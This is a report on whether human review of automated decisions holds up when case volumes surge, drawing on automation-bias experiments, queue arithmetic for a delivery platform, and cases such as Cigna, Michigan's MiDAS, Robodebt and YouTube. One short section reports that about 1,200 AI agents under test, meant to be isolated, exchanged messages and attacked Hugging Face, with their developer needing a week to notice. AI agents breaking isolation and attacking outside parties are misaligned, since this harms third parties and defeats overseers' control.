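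AI support can also improve reviewers' performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI support were better at telling images with cancer from healthy ones and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. Hall (2025) reports that the experiment had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that an overall measure of accuracy rose by 4%, with no difference in reading time. Taib and colleagues deliberately loaded their image set with AI mistakes, so their results show what happens when the tool is wrong but provide little evidence of its average effect.

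### Why people miss errors

Automation bias arises because checking takes effort and the system is usually right, so people stop looking for evidence that it is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts this into a mathematical model in which people who expect fewer errors spend less time checking. A reviewer who overrates the system therefore checks too little, but one who knows its true error rate may also check little if the stakes are low.

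Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) support part of this account. People who worked with AI adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some knew they were checking less, while others didn't notice at the time. A warning about automation bias might help those who didn't notice, but the others had already decided that checking wasn't worth the time.

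Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring, which the EDPS describes as well documented where operators rarely see an obvious failure. Psychologists have mainly attributed the decline either to the fatigue of sustained attention or to monotony, which lets the mind wander. Fatigue is probably the greater risk for a reviewer with 300 files a day, while boredom is probably the greater risk for an overseer watching a steady graph of suspensions.

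A third problem is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. The usual explanation is that people who expect few positive cases demand stronger evidence before they say yes.

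When 10% of cases were positive, taking a majority vote among seven students slightly increased misses. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting an error, at least two will spot it only 35% of the time, but at least one will spot it 78% of the time. Letting any one reviewer block the decision therefore catches many more errors than a majority vote. The EU AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches works this way, since both people must confirm the match. The 35% and 78% figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but Epping and colleagues point out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases tend to make the same mistakes.

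The students had no AI suggestions, so automation bias can't explain their misses. On the platform, automation bias and the rarity of errors could add up. If 95% of fraud flags are right, reviewers learn both that the system is reliable and that "confirm" is nearly always the correct answer. A faulty update that makes 11 in 12 flags wrong should be easier to notice, because errors are no longer rare.

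### Less time for each case

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested review times shorter than the platform's 72 seconds. In the study, 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with each pair on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

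The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the improvement was larger at 2 seconds than at 10. But they would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave. They failed to correct some of its mistakes and also overturned some of its correct answers.

When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level at the 2-second time limit, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a real tendency for hurried reviewers to accept more errors.

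Participants' confidence made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time if they had felt sure. The photographs had disappeared by then, so participants couldn't check them again, whereas a fraud reviewer who has time can go back to the file.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system. They assessed half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone followed incorrect AI advice.

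That 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's mistakes. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did push the experts' wrong estimates further from the truth. Experts relied more on the AI when they had less time, and less if they had long experience or had been confident in their unaided judgement.

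Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed, according to Rosbach and colleagues. Some experiments found that people relied more on automation when hurried, and others found that they relied on it less. Hurrying clearly makes people's own judgement worse, but it is uncertain whether it also makes them accept more of a system's errors.

Both experiments were short. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment finished in about 22 minutes on average, while the platform's reviewers would have to sustain their pace for six hours a day over three days. If attention declines over that time, the experiments would underestimate how many errors get through.

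### Officials, recruiters and lenders

Public officials don't always defer to algorithms. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence of this automation bias. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from both would show no bias on this measure but would still miss errors. The civil servants also took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used for childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

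Child welfare workers in the United States were also unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). They said they disagreed with the algorithm because it put too much weight on historical data and lacked information about the context. These caseworkers had their own knowledge of the family, whereas a fraud reviewer may know only what the screen shows about a courier.

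The best evidence that people can improve on a system is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). In their randomised trial with 4,681 observations, child protection workers received algorithmic support while deciding which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and Grimon and Mills estimate that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone.

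Staff can also respond to predictions in unintended ways. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, hoping the caseworkers would focus on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not by focusing on this group.

The EDPS cites an experiment on recruitment and lending by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time would not necessarily have changed their decisions, because the problem was partly their goals. Reviewers on a platform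 that rewards them for stopping fraud might likewise put that goal ahead of fairness.

People can also trust a system too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its forecasts even though it outperforms human forecasters. After a well-publicised incident, the platform's reviewers might start clearing real fraudsters.

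### Explanations, scores, training and delays

Explaining a system's output does not always help reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. The clinicians chose less accurately when the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research the EDPS cites suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard and people have an incentive to get it right.

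These findings are compatible if explanations help reviewers only when they make the output easier to check. When a courier is flagged for fraud, the explanation "unusual route" sounds convincing but gives the reviewer nothing to check. A map of the courier's route beside that day's road closures could show that the flag was wrong.

The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, which estimate how likely the system's output is to be correct. They help in choosing which cases a person reviews, but the reviewer may still accept a wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people considerably when the model was right but did not help meaningfully when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than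 half the time, even though these were the questions that most needed human judgement.

The EDPS recommends training reviewers with examples of the system's failures and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. This is more promising than telling people that the bias exists. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that people are also less prone to the bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability could backfire if managers investigate only those who overrule the system, as happened to some extent in the Polish employment service.

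Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", deliberately slows reviewers down, for example by making them wait briefly before they can confirm. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) lists it among the proposed remedies for over-reliance, but warns that many such remedies depend on users being aware of their own limits. A forced wait of 20 seconds would take up more than a quarter of a 72-second review, and a reviewer could spend it without checking the case.

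Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's is probably a better use of the time. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the least demanding protection available against anchoring on the AI's answer. It doesn't fully prevent anchoring, since participants in the face-matching experiment also answered first and still gave up some correct answers. It is also hard to arrange on the platform, where reviewers know that every account in the queue already has a fraud flag. The platform could mix in some unflagged accounts and hide the scores, but reviewers would then have more files to read.

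### The EDPS's twelve assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers too optimistic. The experiments support its criticism of some but don't test others.

| Assumption that the EDPS rejects | Do the experiments support the EDPS? |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Not tested |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Not tested |
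| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Yes in medicine and face matching, but less clearly among public officials |
| Decisions aren't automated if a person supervises | Partly. Some people followed wrong output, while others kept their own view |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Not tested. Participants could usually disagree freely |
| People and machines work better together | Mixed. The combination did worse than the system in face matching, but better in child protection |
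| Reviewers have the means to override the system | Not tested |
| Explanations improve oversight | Mixed. Some explanations helped and others misled |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Largely yes. Even experienced radiologists missed many errors |
| Reviewers know what to do | Hardly tested, because researchers gave participants a clear task |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Yes for rare errors and very short viewing times |
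| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Yes in recruitment and lending, where company interests came first |

The untested assumptions may be just as important. Participants in a laboratory have a working button and no manager who dislikes overrides, so a real workplace could easily produce worse results. For those assumptions, the EDPS relies on cases such as the Polish employment service, which show that a problem can happen but not how common it is.

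The EDPS's list is least convincing if read to mean that adding a person rarely helps. Grimon and Mills found a large benefit in a real agency whose staff had information and used it. The platform's reviewers might do as well on a normal day, when they have 12 minutes to read a courier's delivery history.

### How many of 600 errors survive

In the earlier case of a real wave of fraud, 600 of the platform's 12,000 daily flags, or 5%, are wrong. Reviewers spend 72 seconds on each flag, and a suspension takes effect unless they reject it. The low and high detection rates in the table are assumptions. The middle rate, used for comparison, is that of the students who looked for rare cancerous cells.

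| Share of wrong flags that reviewers catch | Caught per day | Wrongly suspended per day | Wrongly suspended in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (assumed) | 180 | 420 | 1,260 |
| 48.9% (borrowed from the cell experiment) | 293 | 307 | 920 |
| 80% (assumed) | 480 | 120 | 360 |

The two assumed rates give results that differ by 900 couriers over three days. The platform would count 36,000 completed reviews in every row.

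Reviewing fewer accounts carefully may save fewer couriers than reviewing every account quickly. If the team gives 12 minutes each to 1,200 accounts picked at random and the platform suspends the rest automatically, the reviewers will see about 60 of the 600 wrong flags. Even if they catch 80% of those, they save 48 couriers, and 552 lose their accounts. Hurried reviewers who look at every account would do better if they caught more than 8% of the errors. Careful review does better if the accounts waiting for review stay open, or if the platform can predict which flags are likely to be wrong.

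Reviewers can also wrongly clear real fraudsters. If they clear 5% of the 11,400, another assumed rate, 570 fraudsters keep their accounts. At the low detection rate, the platform would then make 990 mistakes a day with human review and 600 without it. Participants in the face-matching experiment also did worse than the system alone. Review may still be worthwhile, depending on how much worse it is to suspend an innocent courier than to leave a fraudster active for longer.

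### Testing reviewers with known errors

The platform's real detection rate can't be calculated from its ordinary records. Airport security addresses this problem with Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each threat. According to the EDPS, this keeps them attentive and gives them feedback to learn from. The airport can also calculate a detection rate because it knows how many threats it inserted.

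The delivery platform could do the same with fraud flags, similar to the "mystery shopping" that the Dutch data protection authority recommends. It could take old cases in which a courier later proved their innocence, change the identifying details and return them to the queue with their original flags. The test accounts must not belong to real couriers, or a reviewer who missed an error would suspend a real person. The platform should also include some proven fraud cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

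Using more test cases gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 6 of 20 inserted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%. At 12 minutes each, 100 test cases take 20 hours, which is half the team's spare capacity on a normal day. A hundred cases are enough to assess the team, but each reviewer would get only two or three, which is far too few to judge individuals.

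Inserted cases can also change how people review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, in which 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Users also saw images with known answers and got feedback on them. When 20% of these known images were cancerous, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

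Frequent test errors with feedback could therefore make the platform's reviewers more alert, but the detection rate measured during the test might not hold after it ends. To measure how reviewers normally perform, the platform would need to keep test errors about as rare as real ones, so collecting enough of them would take longer.

Epping and colleagues also found that known answers can improve results without changing reviewers' behaviour. In the group that saw few cancerous cells among the known images, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still left 28% of the cancerous cells undetected. Other users instead estimated the probability that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers used the known images to correct their tendency to underestimate it. The combined, corrected estimates missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. The platform could ask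 reviewers how likely fraud is and correct their answers in the same way, but having nine people judge each flag isn't feasible in a surge.

Tests based on old cases cover only errors that somebody discovered, usually because a courier complained and could prove what had happened. Reviewers could pass every test and still miss a new type of mistake, or one that couriers rarely contest. The platform can partly fill this gap by having experienced staff reinvestigate a random sample of confirmed suspensions without telling them what the first reviewer decided. It should test on busy days as well as quiet ones.

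## What happened to human review when volumes rose

Evidence about real surges comes mostly from lawsuits, audits and leaked documents, because few organisations publish how well their reviewers do on busy days. In some of the known cases, more work arrived than reviewers could handle. In others, managers had already removed the review or reduced it to a signature, and the number of decisions rose because each one took so little work. Adding reviewers might help an overwhelmed team, but it can't help much if reviewers are never given the files.

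| Case | Review required or promised | Volume | Reviewers and what they did | Errors found later | The organisation's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, 2022 | A medical director decides whether care is necessary | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Doctors signed denials in batches | No overall count | It disputes the reported speed and says doctors did review claims |
| Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–2015 | A complete investigation before any finding of fraud | 62,784 findings that nobody appealed | Nobody took part in most cases. In others, staff could apply the system's own rules | About 70% reversed | It defended the system, then paid refunds |
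| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Officials had checked income gaps by hand | Unlawful debts against about 433,000 people | Officials left most of the checking to the people accused | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | The government defended the scheme until a test case in 2019 |
| Michigan in the pandemic | Fraud checks on claims | 3.5 million people paid | The agency hired thousands of staff and removed fraud controls | At least $3.9 billion in improper payments | It said lawmakers had urged speed |
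| YouTube, 2020 | People checked many flagged videos before removal | 11.4 million removals in three months | A smaller team concentrated on the most important work, including appeals | Half of appeals succeeded | It said it had chosen to remove too much |

Most of these cases became public because something had gone wrong, whereas organisations that coped gave nobody a reason to sue. The cases therefore can't show how often human review fails in a surge. They also can't prove that a shared feature, such as approval in batches, caused the failures, since organisations that coped may have had it too. They are more useful for showing how reviews fail and which records contain evidence of the failure.

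### Cigna's signatures

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the others to its medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, who can sign the denials.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported from internal records that in two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims without reading them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..." One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022.

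Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 60,000 hours at the delivery platform's pace of 12 minutes each. That is two months' work for 250 doctors.

Denials multiplied here because Cigna had made them cheap, not because a surge of claims had overwhelmed the doctors. In a surge, cases multiply first and reviewers then cut corners. Under Cigna's usual process, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so for cheap tests, it cost Cigna less to pay the bill. PxDx made denials cheaper. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

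Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who took time to read files would have looked slow.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payments. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

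The dispute may be partly about what the average review time means. A doctor who spends a minute checking the rule behind a batch of 50 denials averages 1.2 seconds per claim. But even Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

ProPublica gives no overall error rate for these denials. It follows one patient, Nick van Terheyden, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his doctor had found the deficiency through this test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. His case may not be typical, since he is a physician and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

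The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In the lawsuit, Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. He relied partly on a California rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 later extended that rule to insurers' use of AI.

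The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he hasn't found that the doctors worked at that speed. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. They had offered no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's statement to that effect. Patients who sue over a process like this may not know whether it was used on their claims.

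By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Those documents could settle how long the doctors took, though a court might still have to decide how long was enough. Under the parties' proposed timetable, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

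Patients suing another insurer, Humana, allege that it disciplines and dismisses employees who depart from the output of a tool called nH Predict, according to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025). If that is true, giving those employees more time would change little. The patients also allege that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before federal judges. Neither allegation has been proven, and the 90% figure may cover only denials that patients appealed.

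### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's record is much fuller because the state eventually reopened its old cases. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency wanted software that could decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's page on a later appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

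The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how the MiDAS system decided that people had committed fraud. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people had claimed. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. It treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed intentional fraud. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, and certain answers led to the same finding even if the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

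The system then billed people for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a bill for $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty after she didn't answer a questionnaire posted to her online account. If someone didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS could intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

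A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and an examiner review each one, but an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. That reluctance might have been a useful check on a system that couldn't judge intent.

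Staff could still take part in a case under the system the agency adopted, but they could make fraud findings using the same "logic trees" as the software. These required a finding of fraud when someone failed to reply, so an employee who followed them would repeat the software's mistakes.

The system's log marked automatic steps with the word "batch". In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but "batch" appeared beside each change from pending to decided to closed. The changes took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages and later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, but the log still gives reason to doubt that an examiner decided her case.

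In August 2017, Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 unemployment fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings.

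The error rate was half as high in cases referred to investigators, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. Nobody assigned cases at random, and the referred cases may have been different from the start. Almost 10,000 wrong findings also got past the investigators, so having a person involved was not enough to prevent errors.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), gave reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had "some level of staff involvement". In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so an honest claim for the other seven weeks would look like fraud.

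One correction to the policy could have prevented nearly 5,000 of these mistakes. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and got information the agency hadn't had.

The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't owed but had not intended fraud. In the cases based on averaged wages, reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to supply them, so the reversals may include a few real frauds. Bridge Michigan describes 40,000 flagged people as having made valid claims, which goes further than the state's account.

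People who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state's Auditor General (Fox 17, 2016). The agency had saved its examiners time on first decisions, but judges, claimants and lawyers then had to spend time on hearings. The backlog included other kinds of appeal, so MiDAS may have caused only part of it.

Around August 2015, 22 months after the launch, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered the automatic fraud findings switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes what followed. In September, a US Labor Department official told her that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not carry one out. Moffet-Massey replied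 that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The Labor Department formally found a violation that November.

Switching off the system didn't help people already accused of fraud. In 2016 US Representative Sander Levin was still pressing the state to "look at everything" (Michigan Public, 2016). After the full review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 it settled a class action for another $20 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

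### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Its welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual tax records. Officials had previously investigated any gaps themselves, and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the agency asked the person to explain the gap. If they couldn't, it often spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

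The press reported at the time that cases had risen from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Officials could pursue that many only because they no longer did most of the checking. A former student who had worked casual jobs might have to find payslips from several years earlier, which an official could have requested from the employer.

In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. The government had defended Robodebt until November 2019, when it conceded in another case that averaging alone could not support the debt. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

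A reviewer who worked carefully within the scheme's rules could not have fixed it. The averages were calculated correctly and the tax records were often accurate, but annual income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. To be useful, a reviewer would have needed the authority to reject the averaging method.

### Michigan in the pandemic

When businesses closed in 2020, claims overwhelmed Michigan's unemployment agency, which had switched off automatic fraud findings five years earlier. The agency paid $39 billion to 3.5 million residents, and state auditors judged at least $3.9 billion of this improper, according to Bridge Michigan.

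This time the agency made the opposite error and was too lax about fraud. A later audit found that it had removed fraud controls from MiDAS under a previous director. It also hired staff very quickly. WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022) reports a finding that the agency hadn't properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new employees. An organisation can evidently add thousands of people in an emergency, but it then has to vet and train them while claims keep arriving.

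In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replied that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to rush money to people in financial trouble. That is a reasonable defence of some errors, because a month's wait may harm a family with no income more than one improper payment harms the state. But Bridge Michigan reported that the state would probably never recover most of the improperly paid money, so the decision to pay quickly was expensive.

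Michigan's two failures had different causes. From 2013 to 2015, the process the agency had designed let it accuse people without human judgement, so more staff applying the same rules would have changed little. In 2020, the agency had too much work, and more trained examiners would probably have helped.

### A week to identify 1,200 agents

Overseers can also fall behind when watching AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

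Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Looking at every message and file for ten seconds each would have taken one person more than 190 hours. Nobody had promised to review each one, so this was a failure of monitoring rather than case review. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it first had to know that they were the source.

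### YouTube's smaller team

YouTube's response to the pandemic comes closest to a surge handled well, though the surge came partly from having fewer reviewers. In March 2020 the company sent many of its reviewers home while videos kept arriving, so each remaining reviewer had more work even before the number of flags changed.

Normally, software flagged videos that might break YouTube's rules, and people checked many of them before removal. With fewer people available during Covid-19, YouTube could either leave more harmful videos online or let software remove more by itself. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, a blog post from August 2020, YouTube said it had chosen to remove more, knowing that some removals would be mistakes. It removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. In sensitive areas such as child safety, it accepted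 lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

YouTube also reduced the harm from those mistakes. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube generally didn't give the creator a strike, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of their channel. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. Appeals doubled from the previous quarter, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube restored about four times as many videos. Later that year, it brought back more human reviewers.

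The company had chosen which errors it preferred before they accumulated, and it published figures that outsiders could use to criticise the choice. Neither Cigna nor Michigan's agency in the MiDAS years did anything similar. HMRC's revised child benefit checks might become another good example, but they haven't yet gone through a surge.

Even YouTube's record has a large gap, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and about 11 million were never appealed. YouTube could also limit the harm from its mistakes more easily than a delivery platform can. It protected creators' channels by withholding strikes, whereas a suspended courier loses income from the first day.

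## Whether the required oversight can be kept up in a surge

The arithmetic of queues and the experiments on reviewers suggest a sceptical argument about the duty itself:

1. The law requires a person to review each case.
2. In a surge, cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them properly.
3. The deployer can't train extra reviewers in time.
4. If the existing reviewers work faster, they catch too few errors.
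5. So deployers can't meet the duty when people need it most.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws. People can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable while letting agencies and vendors escape blame for the harm. Green doesn't limit his claim to reviewers in a hurry, so it applies outside surges too.

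*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They argue that the phrase reassures people without showing what the human does or whether their involvement helps. They also think the law encourages this, since under a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions, an organisation benefits from mentioning a human and explaining nothing more.

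*Humanwashing* relies mainly on a survey of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was already better than people, and raised it where the AI wasn't. A more accurate fraud model could therefore make the delivery platform's reviewers less useful. But the survey's standard is demanding, since a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still beat people working alone. *Humanwashing* is a position paper with no new data, and it doesn't discuss surges.

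*Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito's August 2026 paper on institutions that anyone can send work to, contains the premises about capacity. It cites a surge at Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. The paper also cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This evidence comes from real work rather than from laboratory studies of hurried reviewers.

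### Why keep the duty

Some arguments for human oversight don't depend on error rates. Green lists dignity, discretion and due process among the reasons people give for it. A reviewer can allow for circumstances the rules don't cover, and someone facing a serious decision gets a hearing. These are good reasons for a careful review, but they hardly support a 72-second one in which nobody hears the courier.

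A duty can also be useful when a deployer doesn't meet it. According to an article on Mondaq, a written commitment to human review assigns responsibility and may create an enforceable obligation, even though it doesn't prove that the review works. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because the company had to show that its team had a real effect on decisions, and without the duty they would have had no such claim.

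Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than simply drop human oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

### A duty to decide is not a duty to act at once

Only some laws require a person to review each decision. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the US federal memorandum apply to the system as a whole. The UK lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. The Platform Work Directive and California's SB 1120 come much closer to requiring individual review, because under them a person must make the decision.

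Even those two don't oblige anyone to act against every flagged person. If only a human may suspend a courier and no reviewer is available, the platform can comply by leaving the account open. An insurer with no clinician available can approve the treatment. The duty becomes impossible to meet only when the deployer also insists on immediately suspending or refusing everyone flagged.

Waiting can be harmful too. If a benefits office leaves a new claim undecided, a family goes without money, so the delay harms the person the review is meant to protect. On the platform, leaving an account open until it is reviewed mostly puts the company, its restaurants and its customers at risk.

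The table shows how the main remedies would probably fare if the platform used them during its incident. The Platform Work Directive column applies only in countries that have adopted the directive into national law.

| Remedy | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve reviewers | Allowed | Allowed, and perhaps required | Allowed |
| Review a tenth, suspend the rest automatically | Only under an exception | Not allowed | Generally allowed with safeguards |
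| Review a tenth, leave the rest open | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspend everyone automatically, review later | Only under an exception | Not allowed | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Automatically hold a disputed payment | Depends on how serious the effect is | Unclear | Generally allowed, with safeguards if the effect is significant |
| Clear a group of accounts with one decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
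| Suspend a group of accounts with one decision | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful without safeguards |
| Stop the system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Reserve staff

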